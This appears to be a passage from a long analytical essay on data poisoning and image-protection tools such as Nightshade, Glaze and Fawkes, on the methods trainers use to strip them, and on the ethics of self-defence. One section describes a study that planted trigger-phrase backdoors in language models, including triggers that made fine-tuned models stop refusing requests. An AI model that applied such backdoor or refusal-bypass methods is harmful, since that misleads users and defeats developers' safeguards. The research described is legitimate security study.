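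Nobody has shown that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model. The researchers ran all their tests on open models that they had trained or updated themselves. Shan's dissertation, completed a year and a half after the release, doesn't report any effect on a company's product, and neither does the magazine's long profile of the group. Zhao said on the podcast that some people at AI companies were "not terribly happy" with the work, while others privately supported it, but this doesn't show that any model was damaged.

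It would be hard for an outsider to find out whether Nightshade has damaged a company's model. The number of downloads doesn't show how many altered pictures people have posted, how many of those the companies collected, or how many got through the filters. A company that discovered its model was producing cats when asked for dogs would have little reason to announce it. An outsider who noticed a malformed dog couldn't tell whether Nightshade was the cause, because image generators also make mistakes when their training data hasn't been poisoned.

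Nightshade's developers said they wanted "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" (quoted in MediaNama, 2024), a more modest goal than wrecking models. A company that suspects poison has to search millions or billions of pictures for it, and one that discovers it after training may have to go back to an older version of its model. If this costs enough, buying licences becomes cheaper. Zheng, on the same podcast as Zhao, compared Nightshade to a copyright enforcer and said that companies that use data ethically have nothing to fear. Shan imagines Disney poisoning "Cinderella" in its own pictures and agreeing with other studios on what to do about "mermaid".

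It is unclear whether Nightshade will make companies pay for pictures. Zhao told Scientific American only that it "could theoretically" push them towards licensing. Shan points out that Nightshade would still help an artist if a company detected her altered pictures and threw them out, because then nobody would train on them. It fails if the company can clean the pictures and keep them. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere have cleaned such pictures with a program called LightShed.

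Zhao argues that artists should also replace the files on their websites with altered ones. AI companies constantly need new data, and the altered files will look new to a crawler.

### What 250 documents did to language models

People who want to spoil chatbots often cite a study that the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data that included a small number of poisoned documents. These documents taught the models a backdoor, which made them continue with gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared in the prompt.

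The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each setup three times. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which brought the total to 72 models.

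They measured the gibberish by its *perplexity*. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

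Researchers had generally assumed that a poisoner needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make bigger models safer. Here, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same held when Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to stop refusing requests that contained a trigger. In the Llama tests, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

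This seems to contradict the Nightshade results, in which more clean pictures of dogs required more poisoned ones. The likely explanation is that every clean picture of a dog reinforces the correct meaning of "dog", which weakens the poison. The trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does almost nothing to weaken the backdoor. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may have made up for the extra clean text.

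Anthropic announced the result under a headline about a small number of samples poisoning language models "of any size", but the poisoned models wrote normally without the trigger. The researchers counted this as part of the attack's success, since a backdoor is supposed to stay hidden. Many people wrongly took the result to mean that 250 bad web pages can make a chatbot worse. The blogger behind Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned* noticed people sharing it as proof that the technology is fundamentally flawed, which it did not show.

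"Of any size" also overstates the evidence. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody knows how far the pattern extends. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Earlier studies also found that harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, were harder to plant than gibberish.

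A backdoor needs few documents, so a data holder who wants to mark her text, as *Winter Soldier* did with secret prompts and responses, may not need to supply a large share of the training set. Anthropic also mentions that someone could put a trigger on a website so that a model breaks down when it retrieves pages from there. But a data holder who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean text, and nothing in Anthropic's study suggests that a few hundred documents would be enough. She also has to get her pages into the training set, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing enough of them.

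Filtering may not catch every poisoned document. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), models picked up a fondness for a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, from training text even after a keyword filter and an AI judge had removed every visible sign of it. Adding clean data isn't a reliable fix either, since *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that does little or nothing alone but creates a backdoor once a trainer mixes in clean examples of the same kind.

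### Poisoned code with a warning label

Programmers thought of poisoning their work to protect it before artists did. In 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code, and some of the programmers who had written that code objected. *CoProtector* (2021) proposes that they add poisoned code to their repositories, the online folders where programmers share their work, and openly disclose that they have done so.

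A crawler that respects the notice skips these repositories. If a trainer ignores it, CoProtector's poison makes the resulting model perform worse and plants backdoors in it, which the programmers can later use as evidence that it trained on their code. The labelled repositories contain different amounts of poison, and some contain none, so a trainer who wants to pick out the harmless ones has to do a lot of checking.

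In the researchers' own experiments, the poison considerably reduced the performance of Copilot-like models, and the backdoors could reliably be detected afterwards. There is no public record of anyone catching a commercial assistant this way. Models have also changed a great deal since 2021, and developers now test the code in their training data far more thoroughly.

The label makes CoProtector unlike Nightshade, whose users typically don't say which pictures they have altered. The label also makes the poison very easy to avoid, but this isn't a drawback for a programmer who only wants companies to leave her code alone, because a trainer who avoids the poison has done what she asked.

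### Mazes for crawlers

A website can also target the crawler directly. Nepenthes, a free program, serves pages of junk text whose links lead only to more junk, so a crawler that follows them may spend a long time collecting nothing of value. Tech Edition's *Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth traps web-scraping bots in a maze of decoy pages* mentions that site owners have used it to hold crawlers for extended periods. This shows that Nepenthes can waste a crawler's time, but not whether any of the junk has ended up in a model. Operators can escape the trap fairly easily by limiting the number of pages their crawlers collect from each site.

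In March 2025 Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* brought the idea to a much larger public by announcing a feature that any customer, paying or not, can turn on. When Cloudflare detects a bot that ignores a site's request to stay away, it leads the bot into a set of linked pages written by AI. The company had found that blocking such bots alerts their operators, who then change tactics. The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers* quotes it as calling the result "a never-ending arms race". A bot in the maze may carry on for some time before its operator notices. Following the links also identifies it as a bot, because few people would click through page after page of irrelevant text.

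Cloudflare filled the maze with text based on real scientific facts to avoid spreading false information, according to Fast Feed's *Cloudflare turns AI against itself with endless maze of irrelevant facts*. A crawler sent to copy a newspaper's articles might instead collect several hundred correct paragraphs about cell biology.

The feature hardly counts as poison, although the security expert Bruce Schneier covered it on his blog under the heading *AI Data Poisoning* (2025). A model trained on the pages would learn true information that it probably already had. The trainer loses computing time, storage and the articles it wanted. In the terms used for altered images, the maze denies the benefit without damaging the model, so people who later use the model don't get wrong answers because of it. Cloudflare's announcement describes what the maze is supposed to do to crawlers, but neither the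 company nor anyone else has published a measurement of its effect on models.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain appeared in January 2026. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), its founders work in the AI industry and want to weaken language models because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. They ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to pages of false or harmful material. Much of this material is program code that looks right at first glance but contains small errors.

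By April, supporters had gathered in a Reddit forum. AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026) reported that they aimed to serve a terabyte of poison a day by the end of the year. Some had a more practical complaint than the founders, namely that crawlers were ignoring robots.txt and overloading small websites.

The target of a terabyte a day is about 250 billion tokens, at roughly four characters per token. That is nearly as much as the entire training set of the largest model in the 250-document study. But the target covers everything the sites send out, so it would count the same page again each time another crawler fetched it. Trainers also delete repeated documents and filter out poor-quality text. Anyone, including the people who run the crawlers, can look up where the poison comes from. Code with errors is a particularly poor choice against a trainer who runs programs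 before training on them, because programs that don't work are easy to reject automatically.

The 250-document result gives little reason to expect the project to work, because thousands of unrelated mistakes in thousands of programs share no trigger. To affect the model, they would have to outweigh all the correct code the trainer has collected.

There is no published evidence that Poison Fountain has affected any model. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, two participants debated its value without any measurements to go on. One couldn't see how the leading developers would ever accept defeat and stop. The other replied that even making AI worse for a while would gain time for "a real action".

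### A font that shows readers a different text

Writers can also make the text on the screen differ from the text in the file. ShieldFont, a free font by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, does this. The design press covered it as a new release in July 2026, although Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* dates the project's launch to October 2025.

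A font file can contain rules for displaying some characters as others. Typographers normally use these rules for small refinements, such as joining an *f* and an *i* into a single shape, but ShieldFont uses them to swap whole words. If a journalist writes that a minister signed a treaty, the page's source code might say that the minister *boiled* a treaty, while the font displays "boiled" as "signed". Her readers see the sentence as she wrote it. As TechSpot explains, most crawlers collect the source code without displaying the page, so they take the altered version.

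ShieldFont's designers want both to keep the real text from AI companies and to contaminate their datasets. The font is probably better at hiding the text, because a crawler that reads only the source code doesn't get the original sentence. Whether the altered sentences would harm a model is unknown, because nobody has published a test that trains a model on them, like the tests of TextCloak.

A trainer can also recover the real text easily. A program can display the page as a browser would, take a picture of it and read the words from the picture. It could also use the font file, since every visitor's browser has to download the replacement rules to show the article correctly. Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* notes that the designers have published their toolkit so that people can apply the method to other fonts. Trainers can use the same toolkit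 to learn exactly how the method works. Search engines and the screen readers that blind people use normally work from the source code, so they may pick up the false text even when a determined trainer recovers the real text.

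## How trainers remove or outlast the protections

A better version of ShieldFont won't protect articles that crawlers have already copied. Altered pictures have the same problem. A data holder has to choose a perturbation before publishing and can't change it in copies that other people already have. A trainer can keep those copies for years and try new ways of using them.

### The trainer moves second

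Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, describe this as a game played in rounds. In each round, someone posts new cloaked photos and a face recognition company adds them to its collection. Suppose that in round 10 the company finds a training method that resists every cloak used up to round 5. It can build its system from the photos of those five rounds and ignore the rest. A better cloak in round 11 makes no difference, because the person still has the same face. (Systems that have seen people at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.)

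Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race, in which a new defence can make up for one that failed. To keep a face private, a cloak has to defeat every recogniser that anyone builds for many years. The trainer has the advantage because it acts second and can adapt to the cloak. When someone wears patterned glasses to fool a street camera, the wearer has that advantage, because they choose the glasses after the operator has installed its model.

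"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tested the face cloaks Fawkes and LowKey on pictures of 530 celebrities. Each of 20 trials cloaked all the photos treated as a different celebrity's online pictures, then measured how often a facial recognition system misidentified that person in uncloaked photos.

A company could overcome the cloaks without knowing about them by waiting for newer recognisers. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only for the recogniser its developers had used as a surrogate. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate for its new surrogate and worked on several older recognisers, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey defeated MagFace but failed against a recogniser the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

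Upgrading didn't protect earlier users either. The recogniser that version 1.0 had defeated completely had an error rate of 6% when half of a person's photos carried the old Fawkes cloak and half carried the new one.

A company that doesn't want to wait can use the publicly available cloaking tools to train its system to ignore cloaks. The researchers did this by cloaking photos of other people and fine-tuning a feature extractor on the clean and cloaked versions, labelling both with the same name. Before the fine-tuning, the system misidentified cloaked users in 55% to 77% of clean photos, compared with 8% for people who hadn't used a cloak. Afterwards, cloaked users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate program trained to detect cloaked photos found 99.8% of them, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked.

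A tool could add secret randomness to each user's cloak, so that a company couldn't learn to defeat it by making cloaks of its own. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem, and the randomness still wouldn't stop a company that waits for better facial recognition models.

The argument is strongest for faces. It is weaker for an illustrator, because her style can change and much of the harm from imitation comes while clients are deciding whether to hire her. A cloak that works for two years has protected two years of commissions, even if somebody breaks it in the third. It therefore matters more to her that the cloak works on the day she posts the picture than that it lasts.

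### Cleaning pictures with ordinary tools

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that Glaze often failed to protect artists from imitation. They took the role of a forger who has 18 protected pictures by an artist and wants a generator to imitate that artist. Using work by five historical and five living artists, they tested three tools: Glaze 1.1.1, a similar program called Mist, and Anti-DreamBooth, which is meant to prevent fake pictures of people.

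The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts per artist. Five people recruited online compared each image with one from a generator fine-tuned on *unprotected* pictures, once for style and once for quality. If they preferred the image from the generator trained on protected pictures half the time, the protection had made no difference. A perfect protection would bring that figure close to 0%.

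Even when the forger made no attempt to remove Glaze, raters preferred the imitation of the protected work about 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the figure should have been at most 10%, based on Glaze's original evaluation. They used a standard public script instead of the one Glaze's developers used, and they attribute the gap to small differences in fine-tuning, which artists cannot control.

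The most effective removal method was noisy upscaling. It adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then runs a program that sharpens the picture by generating plausible detail. Because the program was trained on ordinary pictures, it fills in ordinary detail instead of restoring the perturbation. The median score rose above 40% for all three tools.

Noisy upscaling worked about as well for living artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), so one earlier defence of Glaze doesn't hold against it. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had defended Glaze against an earlier removal method partly by arguing that the method did little for artists whose work the generator didn't already know.

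A score of 43% is slightly below 50%, so the forger lost a little quality. Picking the best result from four removal methods made up for the loss, though comparing four attempts with one favours the forger. The raters also weren't artists, who might have noticed more flaws. Most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in their tools.

Glaze's developers confirmed that noisy upscaling weakened version 1 significantly and version 2.0 somewhat. They objected that it removes the artist's own pixels along with the perturbation, which particularly damages faces, textured paintings and high-contrast work. They first tested their own version of the method, and acknowledged that the version by Hönig and colleagues produced better pictures. They then released Glaze 2.1, which is more resistant. Later that year, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising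 results from a removal program trained on pictures treated with version 2.1.

### Learning the tool's habits

Anyone with a copy of Nightshade can make as many pairs of clean and altered pictures as they like. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used this to teach a network what the perturbations look like. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain how it works. The network learns to disregard what a picture shows and to reconstruct only the perturbation, δ̂. A program then measures the entropy of δ̂, roughly how much information it contains. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program treats the picture as altered and subtracts the perturbation:

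*x*(clean) = *x* − δ̂

LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and flagged none of the clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that it removed the perturbations effectively, and that a single network could recognise those made by several tools, including Glaze.

The perturbation differs from picture to picture, but "it's still the same process that is applied," Foerster says in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade perturbations closely follow the picture's content instead of scattering like random noise. This helps hide them from people but gives a detector a regular pattern to learn. Applying one tool after another made the pattern easier to detect, which is a problem for artists like Mignon Zakuga, who runs each new piece through Nightshade and then Glaze.

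Making the perturbations more random would make them harder to learn, but according to the LightShed team, enough randomness might leave the picture unrecognisable to people.

### General-purpose image models

LightShed needs examples from the tools it is meant to defeat. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, February 2026) showed that a trainer can often remove protections without such examples, using publicly available models that redraw a picture according to a written instruction. Most of these models compress the picture into a short numerical description, which tends to keep whatever matters to its appearance, and then rebuild it using what they have learned about clean pictures. A perturbation is faint detail that clean pictures don't have, so much of it disappears in the process.

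The researchers tried this on six protection schemes without adapting the models to any of them. UnGANable, a scheme meant to prevent people from manipulating photos of faces, had blocked every attempt in the test set. After cleaning, 78% of the reconstructed faces matched the right person. Simple blurring achieved 63%, so UnGANable was already fragile.

SIREN marks pictures so that a generator fine-tuned on them will pass the mark to its output. In one test, cleaning the pictures before fine-tuning cut the share of generated pictures that could be traced from 100% to 1.6%. Data holders who only want to prove that their pictures were used therefore have to worry about cleaning too, even though the mark does the trainer no harm.

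The evidence on artistic style is weaker. A program ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for 1.3% of imitations made from Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings. Cleaning the paintings raised this to 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for INSIGHT, a method designed to remove such protections. But even after cleaning, Van Gogh ranked first in only 4.1% of cases. The test also used just 19 paintings by an artist whom image generators already know well, so it is weak evidence about a living illustrator who uses Glaze.

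Newer and larger models were generally better at removing protections. This supports the timing argument, because companies improve these models for other reasons and a trainer can wait for the next one. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design perturbations that would survive cleaning by including the cleaning model in the calculation, but the model still removed them.

### Models that learn from altered pictures anyway

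A trainer can also change the model instead of the pictures. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) hardens an image generator's feature extractor, the part that Glaze and Nightshade are designed to mislead. After fine-tuning on sets of 10,000 pictures containing various shares of Nightshade poison, the hardened generator seldom produced the poisoner's intended output.

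Unlearnable examples are vulnerable to an even more ordinary practice, pretraining. The noise works by giving a network a shortcut that is easier to learn than beaks and feathers, but a network that already recognises beaks and feathers relies less on the shortcut. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, some starting from random weights and others already trained on ImageNet. They tested the original noise of Huang and colleagues and several later kinds. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean pictures, where guessing would give 10%.

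| Noise on the training pictures | Random starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Huang and colleagues) | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| *Robust Unlearnable Examples* | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| BAIT (Li and colleagues) | 10.2% | 14.4% |

The pretrained network reached 84.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures, so the transferable noise hardly lowered its performance. When Li and colleagues replaced its pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the protection gradually came back. Computing the original noise with a pretrained surrogate barely helped, and accuracy was still 59.8%.

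This matters because starting from a pretrained model is the usual way to train on a small dataset. A company that wants to sort a few thousand bird photographs, for example, would be unlikely to start from random weights.

Li and colleagues propose a stronger kind of noise, BAIT. Each class *i* gets its own noise δᵢ, and the program solves

minimise over δ: L(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δⱼ), *y*ⱼ), where *f* has been trained to minimise L(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

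Here *x*ᵢ is a picture from class *i*, *y*ᵢ its correct label, and *j* any other class. The model first learns to label bird pictures with "bird" noise as birds. The program then adjusts the "ship" noise until adding it to a bird picture makes the model label it "ship". Noise that can do this outweighs what the model has learned about birds, so a model trained on the published pictures, which keep their correct labels, relies on the noise.

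BAIT held up well under ordinary image compression. Model accuracy stayed at 27% or below at every setting except the most extreme, which raised it to 68%. But like other class-wise noise, BAIT is easier to expose, and it can't protect pictures already published with an earlier kind of noise.

### Dropped or cleaned?

Glaze's developers think a tool can be worth using even if it doesn't last for ever. They compare theirs to antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters, and expect artists to treat their pictures again after each update. The comparison works for new pictures, but a Glaze update doesn't reach the copies that a trainer already has, whereas an antivirus update protects the whole computer from then on. The Glaze home page describes version 2.2 as adding support for new graphics cards and mentions no change in response to LightShed.

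There will probably always be some perturbation that fools the latest model. In their survey of protective tools for images, Zhang and colleagues argue that networks still respond to faint signals people can't see, despite a decade of changes in design. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that someone could design a cloak against CLIP, which would protect photos posted after that until the next recogniser was released.

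Nightshade's developers also defend it as a deterrent that puts "a small incremental price on each piece of data" that trainers take without permission (quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines*, 2024).

Whether this deters anyone depends on how the price compares with the alternatives. To use invented figures, a trainer might have five billion pictures, a million of them poisoned. If running a detector costs a hundredth of a cent per picture, checking the whole collection costs $500,000, however many are poisoned. Licensing the million poisoned pictures at $1 each would cost twice as much. After the check, the trainer can drop the poisoned pictures at no extra cost, so it has a reason to buy licences only if it needs those particular pictures and can't clean them.

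Shan thinks an artist wins if a company drops her pictures. *Data Leverage* (2020) had similarly argued that if an organisation detects and deletes poisoned data, the poisoning amounts to a "data strike", in which people withhold their data.

That is true of filtering but not of purification. In the notation used earlier, D is everyone else's data and H is the artist's clean files. A trainer who filters ends up with A(D), the result of training without her work, while one who purifies perfectly gets A(D + H), the result of training on her unprotected files. LightShed makes both possible because it identifies altered pictures, which the trainer can then either discard or restore by subtracting the perturbation.

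Whether a trainer drops a protected picture or tries to clean it depends on how much it needs the picture. A company with five billion pictures can spare a few thousand paintings of dragons, and dropping them is simpler than checking that the cleaning worked. A forger who wants to copy one illustrator has nothing to train on without her pictures, and a face search company wants Alice's photos because they show Alice. The claim that filtering is a success is therefore fairly convincing for Nightshade, which targets general-purpose generators, but much less so for Glaze and Fawkes.

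The more easily and reliably a trainer can filter out Nightshade pictures, the more certain an artist who uses Nightshade can be that nobody will train on hers. But filtering also weakens Nightshade as a deterrent, because the trainer risks less by taking everyone else's pictures.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unprotected photo could defeat the cloaks on all of a person's other photos. If a face recognition company discards Alice's cloaked photos, for example, it can still recognise her from one uncloaked picture that a friend posted. They also warn that if cloaks can be detected, the police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

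### Should researchers publish removal methods?

Researchers who break these tools say they are warning people against a false sense of security. Someone who would otherwise have kept her photos offline may post them because she trusts Fawkes, and then she has less privacy than if the tool had never existed. Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about artists, and add that the tools degrade the pictures. Many people could be affected, since artists had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by the time the University of Cambridge announced LightShed in 2025.

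One objection to warning artists publicly is that trainers also learn what works. In computer security, researchers usually tell a program's maker about a flaw so that the maker can fix it before the details are published. Hönig and colleagues gave Glaze's developers advance notice, and the LightShed and image-to-image researchers also informed the toolmakers. But a fix can't protect pictures that trainers have already collected. Publishing a removal method exposes those pictures permanently, while the benefit goes to people who haven't posted theirs yet.

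How much a publication helps trainers depends on what they could have worked out for themselves. Hönig and colleagues mostly combined tools that predate Glaze, and they argue that even low-skilled forgers could have bypassed it from the start. LightShed took more expertise, and its team releases the code only on request and for research. Philip Rieger, one of its developers, told Fast Company Middle East that "the bad guys" wouldn't have informed anyone. A large AI company could probably build its own version, so withholding the code mainly hinders hobbyists.

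Glaze's developers thanked Hönig and colleagues for testing the tool and disclosing the results, but disagreed with what they took to be the paper's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. They believe most artists already understand that the protection won't last. The Glaze website describes the tool as "not a permanent solution", but it also says that adding noise or compressing a picture won't break Glaze, even though the same page lists noisy upscaling as a known attack. An artist who read only the claim about noise and compression could easily be misled.

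Whether to publish an attack on a protection tool depends on what people would do without the tool. A professional illustrator usually has to show her work online to find clients, so she would post it anyway, and a weak cloak only wastes some of her time and slightly lowers picture quality. Someone with family photos can choose not to post them, so false confidence in a cloak could do her lasting harm. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for attacks on Fawkes than on Glaze, and strongest when the attack is so simple that forgers are probably using it already.

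### What happens inside large companies

The researchers ran all of these experiments on public datasets and models they could train or fine-tune themselves, not inside a large developer's training pipeline. Zhang and colleagues note that evidence from outside controlled tests is scarce for every kind of protective tool. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not respond to MIT Technology Review's 2023 requests for comment on Nightshade, according to *New data poisoning tool lets artists fight back*.

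Large companies have the means to clean pictures. When Pleimling and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o on pictures whose watermarks had survived cleaning by an open model, the overall share with a detectable watermark fell from 26% to 6%. But owning such a model is no evidence that OpenAI uses it on training data. A company might just as well drop altered pictures, or train on them without noticing because they are too few to matter or its models are no longer vulnerable.

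An artist can't tell which of these has happened to her work. Marking her pictures might reveal whether a model had trained on them, but judging by SIREN, a company that cleaned the pictures would also remove the mark.

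## The argument from self-defence

An illustrator who alters her pictures to spoil a model is deliberately interfering with somebody else's product. That would ordinarily be wrong, so she needs a justification, and the most natural one is that she is defending herself. Philosophers have studied self-defence mostly through cases of murderers and runaway trolleys, but their conditions carry over to data fairly well. Her argument would go like this:

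1. A trainer who uses the data holder's work without permission wrongs her.
2. The trainer is liable to defensive harm.
3. The holder has no milder remedy.
4. Altering the data has a reasonable chance of protecting her.
5. The harm to the trainer is in proportion to the wrong.

If all five premises are true, she may alter her data.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a person is *liable* to a harm if inflicting it wouldn't violate their rights. An attacker shot by his intended victim, for example, has no complaint and no claim to compensation. But a bystander killed by a trolley that somebody diverted away from five other people kept his right to life, and only the much greater good of saving the five could justify overriding it. So if a trainer is liable, the illustrator owes it nothing for a spoiled model. If it isn't, she has to show that she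 is preventing harm much worse than the damage she does.

### Does training wrong anyone?

Image generators encode statistical patterns from the pictures they trained on and don't normally store the pictures themselves. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) reports that many people therefore think a model doesn't necessarily infringe copyright. Human artists also learn from each other's pictures without asking. The illustrator therefore has to explain what a company does to her that an art student doesn't.

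Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, argues that image generators involve a theft of labour, which could be true even if they never reproduce a picture they were trained on. A company that hires an illustrator, learns what it wants from her 200 paintings and returns them without paying has wronged her, even though she has her paintings back. But she has no such agreement with an AI developer, and art students also benefit from her labour without paying her. Goetze accepts that if the argument is right, many other AI applications also rely on theft.

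Bozenhard discusses two attempts by the philosopher James McIntyre to distinguish a company that trains a model on creators' work from a student who learns from it. In the first, creators have a strong right, like a patent, to control who learns from their work. Human learners can override it because they have a right to freedom of thought, which a model lacks. McIntyre doubts that creators have such a strong right and prefers the second, which compares websites to art galleries. A gallery may let visitors look at the paintings but forbid photography, and a website may likewise admit readers but exclude AI crawlers.

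As Bozenhard objects, this right belongs to whoever runs the gallery. An illustrator who shows her work on Instagram depends on Meta, which trains on public posts going back to 2007. Bozenhard prefers to start from the fact that we can praise or blame human artists for how they use other people's work, but can't hold a model responsible for anything. That difference is real, but Bozenhard hasn't yet worked out what right would follow from it. And since people choose the training data, someone may be answerable for how a model uses it.

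Some artists think the wrong is obvious. Those interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, called training without consent "stealing" and "theft", and one compared it to tracing another fan artist's picture, which their community condemns. But tracing is direct copying, so the comparison takes for granted the point in dispute. The Prindle Institute (2023) has a better argument against one common excuse. People who posted their work before anyone had heard of generative AI can't have consented to this use of it, even tacitly. (It remains to be shown that the trainer needed their consent.)

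The premise that there is a wrong to defend against is most secure where the wrong doesn't depend on copying. A face search company exposes people to strangers even if it never shows anyone their photos. A forger who fine-tunes a generator on an illustrator's pictures to take commissions from her is exploiting her in particular. A company that mixes her 200 paintings into five billion other pictures does neither of these things, and her main complaint is that it used them after she refused.

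An artist may not need to prove she has a right over her style. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich that people can be liable for acting impermissibly even if they violate nobody's rights. On that view, she could concede that she doesn't own the patterns a model learns and still argue that an AI company shouldn't have taken them.

### Trainers who meant no harm

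ByteDance's crawler read a robots.txt file that barred it and took the pages anyway. If that was wrong, the company has little excuse. A student who downloads a public dataset, believing that anyone may use it, is a harder case, and philosophers disagree about whether self-defence justifies harming someone like her.

Some hold that only blameworthy people are liable, which would exclude the student. Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks that a person who is about to violate someone's rights is liable even if she can't help it. Jeff McMahan's view falls in between. His example is a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan considers her liable because she chose to drive knowing that driving is risky. The student is probably liable by that standard too, since a dataset of five billion pictures from the web is almost certain to include work by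 people who object, whereas the driver had only a tiny chance of hurting anyone.

Jonathan Quong argues instead that the driver is not liable, because careful driving is a justified practice and nobody has a right that others refrain from it. He contrasts her with a homeowner who mistakes an innocent caller for an escaped murderer and takes aim at him. The homeowner is liable, however reasonable her mistake, because she treats the caller as lacking a right that he has. A trainer who wrongly assumes that public pictures are free to use makes the same mistake. A defender of AI would reply that training on public pictures is more like careful driving, a useful practice that nobody has a right to be spared. Whether the trainer is liable therefore depends on whether training wrongs anyone.

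Getting the data from somebody else is a weak excuse for training on it without permission. In one of the Encyclopedia's cases, Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison and Andy shoots them at a victim. It seems wrong to excuse Annabel and Annika, and even odder to excuse Andy because he didn't make the arrows. If the wrong lies in the training, the compilers of a dataset are like Annabel and Annika, and the trainer is like Andy.

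However, good faith limits what the illustrator may do. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses a term, "minimally responsible threatener", that covers people who have good reason to believe, mistakenly, that a risky activity won't wrongfully harm anyone. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that innocent aggressors lose only their right against *necessary* defence, while culpable ones lose more.

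The illustrator can't adjust her response to the trainer, because she alters the picture before anyone takes it, so the forger, the student and the company all get the same file. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that self-defence always comes before the act it responds to, yet philosophers have written very little about how likely the act, or the person's guilt, must be. The illustrator can be fairly sure that some crawler will visit, but she has no idea how guilty its operator will be. This uncertainty is a reason to choose an alteration that she could defend to the student.

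### Milder remedies, and not publishing

Necessity can allow a defender to choose an option that does more harm overall than the alternative. Suppose a man can escape a murderer by pushing him off a ledge, which would break the murderer's leg, or by jumping off himself and breaking his own arm. Most people think he may push, though a broken leg is the worse injury. The usual explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less, so the defender should choose the option that does the least harm after this discount.

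The illustrator could add an opt-out to her site, block crawlers, go to court or take her pictures down. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) reports that some artists saw poisoning as the only way to protect their work, because the law was moving too slowly. Blocking has become easier since then, and the major companies' training crawlers mostly respect an opt-out. Neither these measures nor altering the originals affects pictures that trainers already have.

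A remedy has to be available to the person who needs it. A victim who defends himself hasn't used force unnecessarily just because he could have escaped through a hidden trapdoor he had no reason to suspect. Many artists have never heard of robots.txt, so it would be harsh to blame them for not using it. Someone who knows about the switch on her Squarespace site and leaves it off is in a weaker position. She resembles the victim in another of the Encyclopedia's cases, who destroys his own Taser and then claims that he had to use his gun.

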